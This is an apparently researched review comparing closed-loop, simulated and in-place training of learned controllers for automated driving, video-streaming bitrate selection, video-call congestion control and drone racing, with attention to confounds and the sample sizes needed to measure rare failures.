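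Higher scores can also come from harmless adaptation to a simulator. One of Da Col and colleagues' students, a video-based model, raised its score from 3.9 to 37.1 out of 100 with OPTED. Plain cloning alone, on human drives redrawn in the same simulator, raised it to 25.2. Almost two thirds of the gain may therefore come from getting used to the simulator's images and roads, which is little evidence that the model learned to recover from mistakes. The other student got worse with the same cloning, so its gain needs a different explanation.

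### The cost of images, labels and exploration

Rendering realistic images takes most of the time in closed-loop training. In one round of OPTED, on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, 32 runs of 20 seconds each took 524 seconds, including the time the student took to compute its actions. The teacher then labelled about 6,400 states in 13.5 seconds, and updating the student took another 6 seconds. A person could not label states nearly that fast, so an automatic teacher makes DAgger practical at this scale.

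The methods differ greatly in how much experience they need.

| Method | Source of the correct action | Experience with images | Additional training without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoaD | The policy's own path closest to the human's | About 25,000 runs of 20 seconds | None |
| OPTED | Map-based teacher | About 3,300 runs of 20 seconds | 2.5 billion steps for the teacher |
| Self-play (Rowe and colleagues) | Map-based teacher | 150 million steps, with simple graphics | 25 billion steps for the teacher |
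| CLEAR | None, only a reward | 100 million steps | None |

Da Col and colleagues compared training on a teacher's labels with training on rewards alone. Their student received map data instead of images so that reinforcement learning could run to the end. To reach 95% of the teacher's score, the student needed 6,800 nine-second runs with labels and 6.2 million with rewards alone. If the runs had required images, at the speed of the OPTED experiment, training would have taken about 14 hours with labels and about 17 months with rewards alone.

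Simpler images reduce the computation this training needs. The simple graphics that Rowe and colleagues use are about 1,000 times faster to draw than the images from one simulator based on Gaussian splatting. CLEAR needed 32 older graphics processors to run 64 copies of CARLA and eight newer ones for the policy, and training took about six days.

Training with a teacher still requires exploration, and OPTED's teacher went through 22 million runs of its own before it could train a student. But those runs contained no images, so a single consumer graphics card could finish them in about a day, and the teacher can then be reused for any number of students.

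## Does closed-loop training reduce crashes in automated driving?

Gao and colleagues compared closed-loop training with a baseline already trained on simulated disturbances. They adapted openpilot for a 2026 driving competition run by NVIDIA and evaluated it on 433 reconstructed street scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. They first trained it on recorded human drives, including 70,000 frames with a shifted viewpoint. This policy scored zero on 91 scenes because it collided, left the road or strayed far from its route. They then let the policy drive in other scenes over five rounds and retrained it on the states it reached, most of them labelled with a corrective path from a map-based program. This retraining cut the number of zero scores to about 35.

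| Policy | Left the road or route | At-fault front collisions | Other | All zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After training on human drives | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After five closed-loop rounds | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| The same, without the speed limit for a car ahead | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

The shipped openpilot takes no route as input and cannot turn at junctions, so its 247 failures are a poor baseline. The drop from 91 failures to 35 is more informative. Much of it came in turns, where route departures fell from 21 scenes to 3 and road departures from 14 to 6.

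### What the ablations isolate

To find out which data mattered, Gao and colleagues retrained the final policy with one type of sample missing. Without the self-correction samples, which are states from the policy's own runs labelled with a path back, the mean score fell by 0.117 from 0.907, and the failures looked much like those of the policy before its closed-loop rounds. Without the perturbed recordings, the score fell by 0.063, even though the training data still contained every state from the policy's own runs. The simulated disturbances therefore added something those runs lacked. This may be because perturbations surround every recorded frame, while the runs contain only states that an earlier policy reached, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

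These tests don't fully isolate the effect of each type of sample. Each test changes only the last training stage and reuses the runs from the full procedure. The policies that produced those runs had already trained on perturbed recordings, so the 0.063 does not measure the effect of never using such recordings. The two types of sample also differ in their states, labels and number, so the drop of 0.117 combines the effects of all three. The 273,000 self-correction samples have labels from a program that plans a way back, while the 70,000 perturbed samples keep the human's recorded path as their target.

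The training signal clearly matters. Gao and colleagues used another 41,000 states from the policy's own runs, which had penalties but no target path. Adding these states to a version trained without corrective paths raised the score by 0.111, but most of that gain disappeared when the penalties were switched off.

The 433 scenes were also not a fully independent test, because Gao and colleagues used them to choose their training recipe. An earlier version of their controller came third on the competition's private test.

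### Why front collisions did not fall

The policy caused about 15 front collisions both before and after the closed-loop rounds, and the count stayed between 12 and 18 under every change to the training data, because nothing in the training taught the policy to brake. The corrective paths could speed the car up but never slow it down, and the penalties could only shift its path sideways. Braking still depended on openpilot's original estimate of the car ahead and a hand-written rule that uses this estimate to limit speed. When Gao and colleagues removed that rule, front collisions rose to 76.

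The training may have contributed to some of the remaining crashes. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of the human driver by a median of 2.0 seconds. Gao and colleagues suspect two rules that keep the car from driving too slowly, one in the corrective paths and one in the software that sets its speed. They did not test either rule on its own, or test whether closed-loop training could teach the policy to brake.

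Reinforcement learning can provide a training signal for braking, because its reward can penalise collisions directly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving policy that the carmaker trained in a learned world model, with penalties for colliding and for coming within three seconds of a collision. The policy collided in 4 of 1,000 simulated scenes, against 12 for the better of two policies without this training, and made almost the same progress. These counts are small enough that chance could explain part of the difference. The test also used the same world model as the training, so the policy may have adapted to that model's peculiarities.

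Rowe and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one planner in three ways and testing each version in HUGSIM, another simulator built from recorded streets. HUGSIM's driving score, here out of 100, combines safety with progress. The planner scored 18.6 when trained by behavioural cloning, 30.1 by DAgger with a single learning car, and 33.2 by DAgger with self-play.

Rowe and colleagues also measured collision speed for a second planner. The version cloned from human drives crashed at 5.27 metres per second on average and the self-play version at 1.95, which is about a seventh of the kinetic energy for the same car. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the cloned version scored higher, at 32.5 to 21.6. It tended to drive fast enough to escape them, while the self-play version gave way and often got stuck.

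Across all scenes, this cloned planner scored 35.7 and the self-play version 38.5. But when Rowe and colleagues added artificial examples of recovery to the cloned planner's data, it reached 38.1 without any closed-loop training. The self-play version used no human driving paths as targets, so closed-loop training is not the only difference between the two. Still, the result suggests that well-chosen simulated disturbances can provide much of the benefit of closed-loop training.

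### Dangerous scenes as training data

Designers can also use simulated danger to teach the braking and swerving that Gao and colleagues' policy, Lao Siji, never learned. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) took reconstructions of ordinary recorded drives and put one car in each scene on a collision course. A path-planning program then calculated a swerve or a stop to avoid the crash. They trained two existing planners on 100 of these scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones. The training was open-loop, because the planners learned from fixed examples rather than from their own runs. Only the test was closed-loop, with 2,000 runs per planner in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders its images with different software.

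| Collision rate in the test | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after | UniAD before | UniAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle | 69.0% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Stationary vehicle | 56.3% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Vehicle from the side | 32.8% | 14.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Overall | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate almost halved, while UniAD's barely changed. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the planners' designs explain the difference. SparseDrive chooses from a list of candidate paths, to which they had added nine evasive ones, whereas UniAD had to learn evasion by adjusting its existing network. They did not test this explanation, but they did show that the longer list alone was not enough, since without the new training it raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%. The 28.2% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because they chose the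 version of SparseDrive that did best in closed-loop tests, and further training made it worse.

Training can therefore greatly reduce collisions without using the policy's own states, if the examples teach the right manoeuvre. The planner may still be unable to use those examples, a problem that open-loop tests did little to reveal.

### Accurate predictions and poor driving

Open-loop tests usually measure how far a planned path lies from a single reference path. On 20 dangerous scenes that Theocharous and colleagues kept out of training, UniAD's error three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0, and the share of its plans that would hit something fell from 9.6% to 3.6%, but its closed-loop collision rate did not improve. SparseDrive's error rose from 2.0 metres to 2.4 on the same scenes, yet it crashed far less in closed-loop tests. A planner that swerves left where the reference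 path swerves right has a large error, but it may avoid the crash just as well.

Goff and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared comma.ai's two closed-loop policies with one trained only on recordings. They ran the driving tests in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that none of the three policies had trained in. The tests covered changing lanes and returning to a good lane position.

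| Test | Open-loop training | Closed-loop, redrawn images | Closed-loop, world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Prediction error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the smallest prediction error failed most of the driving tests, which started the car slightly out of position. Goff and colleagues tested steering but not braking, and they did not count collisions. The open-loop policy learned from unaltered recordings, so the comparison does not show how much training on shifted images alone would have helped. It is therefore a weaker test of closed-loop training than the one by Gao and colleagues, whose baseline trained on shifted viewpoints.

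Selecting a policy by its prediction error can lead to a less safe choice. Gao and colleagues trained a policy for longer on human recordings, and it had the lowest prediction error of several similar variants. It also caused 18 more at-fault collisions and road departures than the comparison policy, the largest increase among those variants.

Driving models can also rank differently in AlpaSim than on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths from recorded situations without having the car drive them. Gao and colleagues compared six models on NAVSIM. DrivoR, which had no closed-loop training, came first with 93.7 points out of 100, and Lao Siji scored 88.5. In AlpaSim, DrivoR failed in 217 of the 433 scenes, about six times as many as Lao Siji.

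Part of this reversal comes from familiarity, because only Lao Siji and one other of the six models had trained in AlpaSim. In HUGSIM, where Gao and colleagues did no training, Lao Siji no longer beat the best open-loop model, scoring 46.0 out of 100 to WA-JEPA's 46.1. Closed-loop training had still helped openpilot, which scored only 18.2 as shipped, but most of that gain came from driving further. The shipped model often stalled, so it completed only 22% of its routes on average and had the best collision score of the six.

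According to Yang and colleagues, open-loop tests cannot measure how errors accumulate, how road users affect one another or whether a car can recover. How errors accumulate depends strongly on how often a planner revises its path.

### Replanning more often

Most planners predict a path for the next several seconds, follow the first part of it, then plan again. Frequent replanning should make driving safer because each plan uses newer information, but every plan after the first also starts from a state that the planner's earlier decisions produced.

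Yadav and Meisen (2026) tested this with two versions of one network in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*. One trained only on recorded states, and the other also trained on states its own predictions led to. The table gives the percentage of collisions in six-second simulated drives based on nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, and on aerial recordings of a busy Frankfurt intersection.

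| Time between plans | nuScenes, open-loop training | nuScenes, closed-loop | Frankfurt, open-loop training | Frankfurt, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 2 s | 2.49 | 2.18 | 3.19 | 1.33 |
| 1 s | 2.74 | 2.00 | 10.13 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.10 | 14.04 | 5.81 |

Open-loop and closed-loop training give nearly the same result when the network makes a single six-second plan, because none of its own earlier plans affect the starting state. If it makes a new plan every half second, 11 of the 12 plans start from a state that its earlier plans led to. The network trained open-loop then collides about ten times as often at the Frankfurt intersection as it does with a single plan.

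In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) found the same pattern on three collections of recordings and with a second network design. At half-second intervals, closed-loop training reduced collisions by 17% to 35% and road departures by 10% to 67%. On nuScenes, the two versions collided equally often during the first 1.5 seconds of a drive, and their collision rates differed only after that. The benefit therefore came from errors accumulating more slowly rather than from better individual predictions. The two studies share authors and some of their nuScenes results, so neither independently confirms the other.

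Closed-loop training can also fit a policy too closely to one replanning interval. When a later plan is wrong, a training algorithm can trace the error back through the car's movement and adjust the earlier plan as well. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the network then learns to reach states from which prediction is easy, instead of learning to recover from bad ones. Models trained this way had their lowest collision rate at the interval used in training. When they stopped the algorithm from adjusting earlier plans, the models also did well at shorter intervals.

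Even then, the closed-loop versions collided more often when they replanned every half second than when they replanned every second. Working systems replan even more frequently. Lao Siji, for example, replans ten times a second, and neither study tested rates that high.

### Traffic that cannot react

In both studies, and in AlpaSim as Gao and colleagues used it, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, which can make safe driving look dangerous. Gao and colleagues had this problem when they tried to teach their policy to stop exactly where the human had stopped and for the same length of time. The score did not measurably improve. The simulator gave no credit for obeying traffic lights, and a policy that stopped correctly but started late was hit from behind.

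Replay can also exaggerate the consequences of a real mistake. Most of the front collisions with known timing happened when Lao Siji was ahead of the human driver. Some real drivers would have braked for a car that pulled out two seconds early, but replayed drivers don't react to it. Such a collision still points to a mistake by the policy, but the simulated crash rate may be higher than the real one.

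A policy trained on replayed traffic learns that other drivers never respond to it. Yadav and Meisen point out that such a policy can learn to wait for a gap that the recording guarantees, without learning how to negotiate a merge. So they trained some versions with simulated neighbours that were supposed to react. These versions collided slightly less often at most replanning intervals (for example, 2.24% against 2.38% at two seconds), but more often at half a second (3.35% against 3.08%).

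In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav and colleagues treat the same figures as a tie, because the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. They also explain that the experiment could not settle the question because it had in effect compared two kinds of traffic that did not react. They had given each simulated neighbour its recorded destination to keep it realistic, and the neighbours then followed their recorded paths almost exactly.

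Rowe and colleagues used self-play training, in which the other vehicles react, and it scored 3.1 points higher than DAgger with a single learning car. But self-play also produces training data from every vehicle in the scene, so the reactions may explain only part of the gain. It is still unknown how much safer a policy becomes when it trains among drivers who react like people.

### A stunt outside its training conditions

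Closed-loop training covers only the states that a policy reaches in its training conditions. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) examined a controller that performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Its developers had tuned it through repeated simulations on dry asphalt, always from the same starting state, and reported a 90.11% success rate.

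Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials, varying the weather, the waiting time before the start and the settings for when the controller moves from one phase of the turn to the next. They accepted only 16.9% of the trials, those in which the car turned to within 10 degrees of the target and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end.

This drop overstates the effect of unfamiliar conditions, because the phase settings are part of the controller. Six of the twelve combinations of settings never produced an acceptable turn, and the best one did so in 54 of 96 trials. No trial succeeded when the turn began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension. Without those trials, the best combination succeeded in 54 of 72, or 75%.

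The effect of weather was less clear. The controller's success rate was about the same in rain (22.6%) as in clear weather (20.1%), though the simulated road was much more slippery in rain. Its success rate in fog was 4.9%, but the car was already rolling at the start of those trials, so fog may not have caused the lower rate.

The results also depended on the test used to measure success. By the simulator's own test, which measured the car's direction at the end of the whole run, the best combination of settings succeeded 54.2% of the time. With those settings, the car never completed the turn while the controller was active. It had typically turned 158 degrees when the controller stopped, and it coasted through the rest of the turn.

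The study did not compare training methods, so it cannot show whether varying the conditions during training would have prevented these failures. But it shows that a high success rate from closed-loop training may hold only for the settings and starting state used to obtain it.

### Evidence from real vehicles

None of these studies reports collisions on public roads by training method. The largest set of road data comes from Goff and colleagues, who released both of their closed-loop policies to 500 openpilot users for about two months. Users made 47,047 trips with the policy trained on redrawn images and had the system switched on for 48% of the distance. They made 40,026 trips with the policy trained in a world model and had it on for 52%. This shows that people found both policies usable, but engagement does not measure safety. The users supervised the car and could take over at any time,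 and conventional cruise control handled its speed. Goff and colleagues did not release the open-loop policy for comparison.

Simulated results may still help predict how a driving policy performs in real cars. Xiaomi's engineers ran six versions of their policy both in their world model and on real vehicles. For dangerous lane changes and late braking, the versions ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real tests, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. Six versions from one company are a small sample, and the simulated failure rates could be wrong even if the ranking is correct.

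Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a crash test on a real car in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They inserted a parked vehicle into reconstructed street scenes, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, and used a rule-based driver to show the correct response. After each of five rounds of training, they produced more of the kinds of scenes in which the model still failed. However, the training images followed the rule-based driver's path rather than the model's own.

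On a full-size car, one model passed the hidden pedestrian safely in 1 of 5 attempts before this training and in 4 of 5 afterwards. If the training had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Luo and colleagues' real-car test compared the model only with its version from before the training, so it does not show whether other ways of training on the same kind of scene would have worked as well.

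Luo and colleagues' simulated tests give a better idea of what the model learned. The share of dangerous moments in which its planned path avoided the pedestrian rose from 39.0% to 76.5%. The model did this mainly by slowing before it reached the parked vehicle, and its braking after the pedestrian appeared remained limited. The training also included matching scenes without a pedestrian. When they left those scenes out, the share of collision-free plans rose to 94.4%, but only because the model braked whether or not it had a reason to.

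## What did a live trial of video streaming show about training in place?

Video streaming is one of the few fields in which researchers have compared learned controllers on real users in a randomised trial. They can do this because a mistake only freezes the viewer's video for a few seconds. These stalls don't endanger anyone, but like physical crashes they are rare and happen mostly in unusual conditions.

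### Choosing the next chunk

For each chunk of video, the controller chooses one of several versions with different file sizes. Downloaded chunks wait in a buffer, and playback stalls if the buffer runs out before the next chunk arrives. A larger version usually looks better but takes longer to download, which leaves less video in the buffer when the controller makes its next choice.

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, give each chunk a score:

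score = Q − λ|Q − Q′| − μ × max(T − B, 0)

Q is the chunk's picture quality in decibels, Q′ is the previous chunk's quality, T is the download time and B is the length of video in the buffer, in seconds. They set λ to 1 and μ to 100, so a one-second stall offsets 100 decibels of quality.

Only T is unknown when the controller chooses. Yan and colleagues' controller, Fugu, predicts it with a small neural network. The network takes the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, some connection statistics, and the size of the proposed chunk, and outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time. A conventional planner then finds the versions of the next five chunks that give the highest expected total score, sends the first, and plans again.

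Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds, the last chunk had a quality of 17 decibels, and the planner looks only one chunk ahead. A large chunk would keep the quality at 17, with a 95% chance of arriving in 2 seconds and a 5% chance of taking 5 seconds. Its expected stall is 0.1 seconds, so its expected score is 17 − 0 − 10 = 7. A small chunk with a quality of 14 is certain to arrive in time and scores 14 − 3 − 0 = 11, so it is the better choice. If the network gave only the most likely time, 2 seconds, the large chunk would appear to score 17.

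The network is easy to train in place because it only makes predictions. Each download reveals within seconds what the network should have predicted, so ordinary viewing supplies the training data without experiments on viewers. Fugu trained on records from all the controllers in the trial, so its data included situations that other controllers produced.

### The Puffer trial

Yan and colleagues ran the trial on Puffer, a free website that streamed six US television channels from a server at Stanford. Software randomly assigned each session to a controller, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams from about eight months of 2019, totaling 13.1 years of video.

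| Controller | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Planner with a network trained in place | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Cautious planner with an average of recent speeds | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| BBA | Simple rule based on how full the buffer is | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
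| MPC-HM | Planner with an average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |

Viewers lost about 4.7 seconds per hour to stalls with Fugu, compared with about 6.8 with BBA, a simple rule. Fugu was the only controller that beat BBA on both stalls and picture quality. RobustMPC-HM stalled about as little as Fugu, but its picture was clearly worse.

Fugu also differs from the other controllers in design, so these results do not show how much of its advantage came from training in place. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of Fugu in an emulator and, from January to April 2019, randomly assigned viewers to one of the two versions or to one of the other controllers. The emulator replayed download speeds that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had recorded on home connections, a method Pensieve's developers had also used. With real viewers, the emulator-trained Fugu did far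 worse than the version trained in place, and worse than every other controller in the test.

This is strong evidence against that particular emulator, but the two training sets differed in several ways. The FCC's connections had a markedly different range of speeds from Puffer's. The emulator also gave every connection the same 40-millisecond delay, and its clients played the same ten-minute clip repeatedly. The test can't show which of these differences hurt performance, or whether a better emulator would have been good enough.

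The emulator also predicted poorly which controller would do best. In emulation, Pensieve stalled the least and MPC-HM had the best picture. With real viewers, the order changed, and BBA matched or beat both.

### Local data are not enough

Pensieve had trained partly on the FCC recordings, so Yan and colleagues retrained it on download speeds recorded from Puffer's viewers. In a live comparison in January 2020, with 3.8 stream-years of data, the new version did better than the original but significantly worse than both Fugu and BBA. Yan and colleagues do not count this as training in place. The recordings were real, but a simulator still generated the response to each of Pensieve's choices.

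The simulator may not be the only reason Pensieve lagged. Its reward counted bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, instead of picture quality. Unlike the other four controllers, it also had no information about the quality of each version of the upcoming chunks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Pensieve might have done better with this information.

Simplifying Fugu's predictor removed its advantage, even though the training data still came from Puffer. A version that predicted a single download time instead of probabilities spent five times as much of its time stalled as the full version, although that test included only 39 days of video. A version with a linear model in place of the neural network stalled 2.5 times as much, in a test with 448 days of video.

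Retraining Fugu on recent data made no measurable difference either. Yan and colleagues compared a version retrained every day on the previous two weeks of viewing with four versions trained in February, March, April and May 2019 and then left unchanged. The comparison covered 10.7 stream-years, during which the oldest version was up to 11 months out of date. Perhaps Puffer's viewers and their connections changed little in that time, or two weeks of data already covered most of what Fugu needed to learn.

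### A simulator with better-chosen recordings

In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a controller trained in simulation could beat Fugu on Puffer. Like Pensieve, their controller, Gelato, learned by reinforcement learning to choose chunks directly. Unlike Pensieve, it had a reward based on picture quality and received the size and quality of each version of the upcoming chunks.

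Gelato trained on 40,000 recordings of Puffer streams from April and May 2021. Most came from fast connections, where almost any choice works. The average speed was too low for the highest-quality video in fewer than 6.5% of the recordings. If training draws recordings at random, it includes few of the connections where the controller's choices matter most.

Patel and colleagues corrected this with a method called Plume, which groups recordings that are similar in features such as average speed and how much the speed varies. In the version they tested live, the chance of drawing a recording is inversely proportional to the size of its group. For example, if 95% of recordings are in a fast group and 5% are in a slow one, each slow recording is 19 times as likely to be drawn as each fast one, so the two groups are drawn equally often.

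The live test ran from October 2022 to October 2023 and covered 58.9 stream-years. Gelato with Plume spent 78% less time stalled than a February 2019 version of Fugu, 81% less than BBA, and 75% less than a controller tuned with CausalSim. Gelato's average picture quality was higher than that of all three, but it varied more from chunk to chunk than Fugu's.

The Fugu in this comparison had trained more than three years earlier, which might have put it at a disadvantage. But *PLUME* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, also compared Gelato with the Fugu that retrained every day. Over 25.5 stream-years in 2022, Gelato with Plume again had fewer stalls and a better picture.

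Much of Gelato's advantage came from the choice of recordings. In the year-long test, a version that drew its recordings at random stalled 45% less than the CausalSim controller, while the version with Plume stalled 75% less. The Plume version therefore stalled less than half as much as the random one. In the 2022 test, the random version had a better picture than the older controllers but stalled about as much as they did. These comparisons involve only one trained network for each method, the best of four, so luck in training could explain part of the difference.

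Gelato's success weakens the case that a controller must learn from a live network's responses. Its simulator replayed recorded speeds, which assumes that the controller's choices don't affect the network's speed. This exogenous-trace assumption often fails in streaming. Patel and colleagues point out that Plume changes which recordings the simulator uses but doesn't make the simulator more realistic. On Puffer, good coverage of difficult connections apparently made up for that flaw.

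However, the recordings came from Puffer, so Gelato's training matched its deployment in one important respect. A simulator can replay slow connections as many times as the designer likes, so they can appear more often in training than on a live service. The results suggest recording the conditions on the deployed system, then replaying the rare ones more often in training.

Coverage also helps a predictor that trains in place. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) retrained Fugu's network on Puffer data selected to improve its worst predictions. Over 10 stream-years of live use, the new version spent 14% less time stalled, with almost the same picture quality. It needed retraining only seven times in about nine months, including four times in the first eight days. Given the error margins that Yan and colleagues found, chance could explain part of the 14% difference, but the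 change is in the same direction as the Plume result.

### The same controllers away from Puffer

All these live results come from one server at Stanford and one group of viewers, who must be in the United States to watch. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes Puffer a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The viewers also select themselves, because people whose video often stalls are less likely to return. As evidence, the paper notes that the February 2019 version of Fugu stalled about 50% less in February 2025 than when it was new, without being retrained. Faster home connections could also explain some of that improvement.

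To test the controllers elsewhere, the researchers set up servers in São Paulo, Zurich, Mumbai and Ohio and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch. Gelato had fewer stalls than Fugu on Puffer, but in this test it spent nearly four times as much of its time stalled as Fugu did. BBA, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu but had a worse picture.

Plume's advantage in stalls also disappeared. Gelato stalled 277% more than Fugu when trained with Plume and 265% more when trained without it. Plume can give more weight to the rare connections in Puffer's recordings, but it can't add kinds of connections those recordings lack.

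Fugu's network had also trained only on Puffer's data, yet Fugu coped much better with the new conditions. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to its hybrid design. The design may have helped because Fugu's planner always accounts for how much video is in the buffer, whatever the network predicts, while Gelato had to learn its whole strategy from Puffer's recordings.

Their data cover only 510 hours of viewing, including 302 from Zurich and 20 from Mumbai, and the average viewer watched for less than three minutes. Detecting a nearly fourfold difference takes much less data than detecting a 15% difference, so the main result is probably not due to chance, but the figures for single cities are less certain. All the controllers stalled more in Ohio than on Puffer, so distance from the United States can't be the whole explanation.

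*NSMA* (2026) gives further evidence that learned streaming controllers depend on conditions similar to those in their training data. Pensieve and two other learned controllers performed much worse than rule-based ones on three networks unlike those they were trained on.

### Learning from logs without experiments

Logs from a running system can also train a controller that chooses actions directly, without a simulator. *Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did this for video calls, where about every 50 milliseconds a controller sets how fast to send data. Calls cannot build up a reserve of video, so sending too much data soon freezes the picture.

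Reinforcement learning during real calls would expose people to the controller's early mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues trained a controller by trial and error on a test system that switched back to Google Congestion Control (GCC), a widely used set of hand-written rules, when it detected trouble. Still, 43% of the training calls froze more than under GCC.

Mowgli instead learns from logs of calls that GCC controlled. GCC usually makes the right adjustment, but late. In one example, it took 3 seconds to reduce its sending rate after the connection slowed, and the picture froze. The logs therefore contain the right action shortly after it was needed. A program that knew the network's true capacity cut freezes by 80% using only rearranged actions from GCC's logs.

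The logs don't show what would have happened if GCC had acted differently. Mowgli trains one network to estimate the long-term reward of each action and another to choose actions with high estimates. An action that GCC never took in a similar situation may get a high estimate by mistake, and the second network would then learn to choose it. Mowgli's training therefore lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions relative to those in the logs. Without this correction, the freeze rate at the 90th percentile of calls was 11.3 times as high.

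In emulation, Mowgli reduced that freeze rate from 7.09% to 2.87%. Agarwal and colleagues then collected over 8 hours of GCC calls on real mobile networks in two US cities, trained a new controller on them, and tested it in the same cities and in two others. The new controller sent more data than GCC, which generally means a better picture, but the difference in freezes was not statistically significant. They had no access to a commercial service's logs, so nobody yet knows how well the method works at that scale.

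Mowgli also needs training logs that cover the conditions it will run in. A version trained on logs from newer mobile networks did badly on wired and older mobile connections, where its 75th-percentile freeze rate was about 40 times that of a version trained on logs from those connections. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a version on both sets of logs, the rate was 1.00%, close to the specialised version's 0.77%.

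### How much data a comparison needs

Stalls are rare, so small reductions in them are hard to measure, even with hundreds of thousands of streams. Only 4% of the streams in Puffer's main analysis stalled. Slow connections made up 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls, so they had about 30 times as much stalling per hour as fast ones. A controller that happens to get a few more viewers with slow connections will look worse than it is.

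Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about 2 stream-years of data to reliably distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. Even this may be too little for stalls alone, since with at least 2.5 stream-years for each controller, the 95% confidence interval for the time stalled still extended 13% to 21% either side of the estimate. Earlier studies had claimed improvements of 10% to 15% from much shorter experiments.

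Reinforcement learning on live viewers would be slow for the same reason. The method changes the controller slightly and checks whether the reward improves, and on Puffer each check could take weeks. A simulator avoids much of the noise by running both controllers on the same recordings. But using more recordings doesn't help if they leave out something important about the real network.

Large companies have much less trouble with noise. Puffer collected about 60 days of video per day, so collecting 2 stream-years took all of its traffic for about 12 days. Yan and colleagues put YouTube's load at more than 60 million simultaneous streams, or about 2 stream-years of viewing every second. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) describes a ten-day test on a commercial service, with 30 million daily users, that measured a 1.29% reduction in stalling to within about 0.1 percentage points.

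The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, where each trial usually costs far more. Suppose one controller fails in 2% of trials and another in 1%. A standard formula gives the number of independent trials each controller needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the controllers are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.01, n is about 2,300, so the test would produce roughly 46 failures of one controller and 23 of the other.

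If both failure rates are ten times lower, the test needs about ten times as many trials, or 23,500 per controller, to produce about the same number of failures. Smaller improvements also take more trials to detect. Detecting a 15% reduction in the failure rate, from 2% to 1.7%, takes about 32,000 trials per controller. A laboratory that runs 50 robot trials a day would need about three months to distinguish 2% from 1%, and more than three years to distinguish 2% from 1.7%.

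## What does training on real hardware change for robots and medical devices?

Robots produce far less data than a streaming service. A laboratory often has only one machine, every trial takes time, and a bad trial can break something. Most researchers therefore use real data only to correct a simulator or to adapt a controller already trained in one, though a few train a controller from scratch on the machine.

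### Fifty seconds of real flight

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that flies through a course of square gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. Its policy, a small neural network, takes an estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation and outputs the total thrust and rotation rates.

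Kaufmann and colleagues first trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, without randomising the drone's dynamics. They then used the policy to fly a real drone for three runs, about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system measured the drone's true position. The recordings showed two kinds of error in the simulator. At racing speed the camera images blur, so the drone's estimate of its position drifts. The real drone also accelerates a little differently from the simulated one.

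They fitted a separate model to each error. The drift differs from run to run, so they used Gaussian processes, statistical models that generate random curves. The simulated error therefore changes gradually during a flight, as real drift does. The acceleration errors were nearly the same whenever the drone was in a similar state, so the simulator finds the five most similar recorded moments and adds their average error to the acceleration it calculates.

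The policy then trained in the corrected simulator for another 20 million steps, a fifth of the number in its original training. Repeating the procedure with new flights made almost no further difference.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent's drone, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The policy received no information about its opponent, so it could not have learned to avoid the other drone by training with a more accurate model of its own drone.

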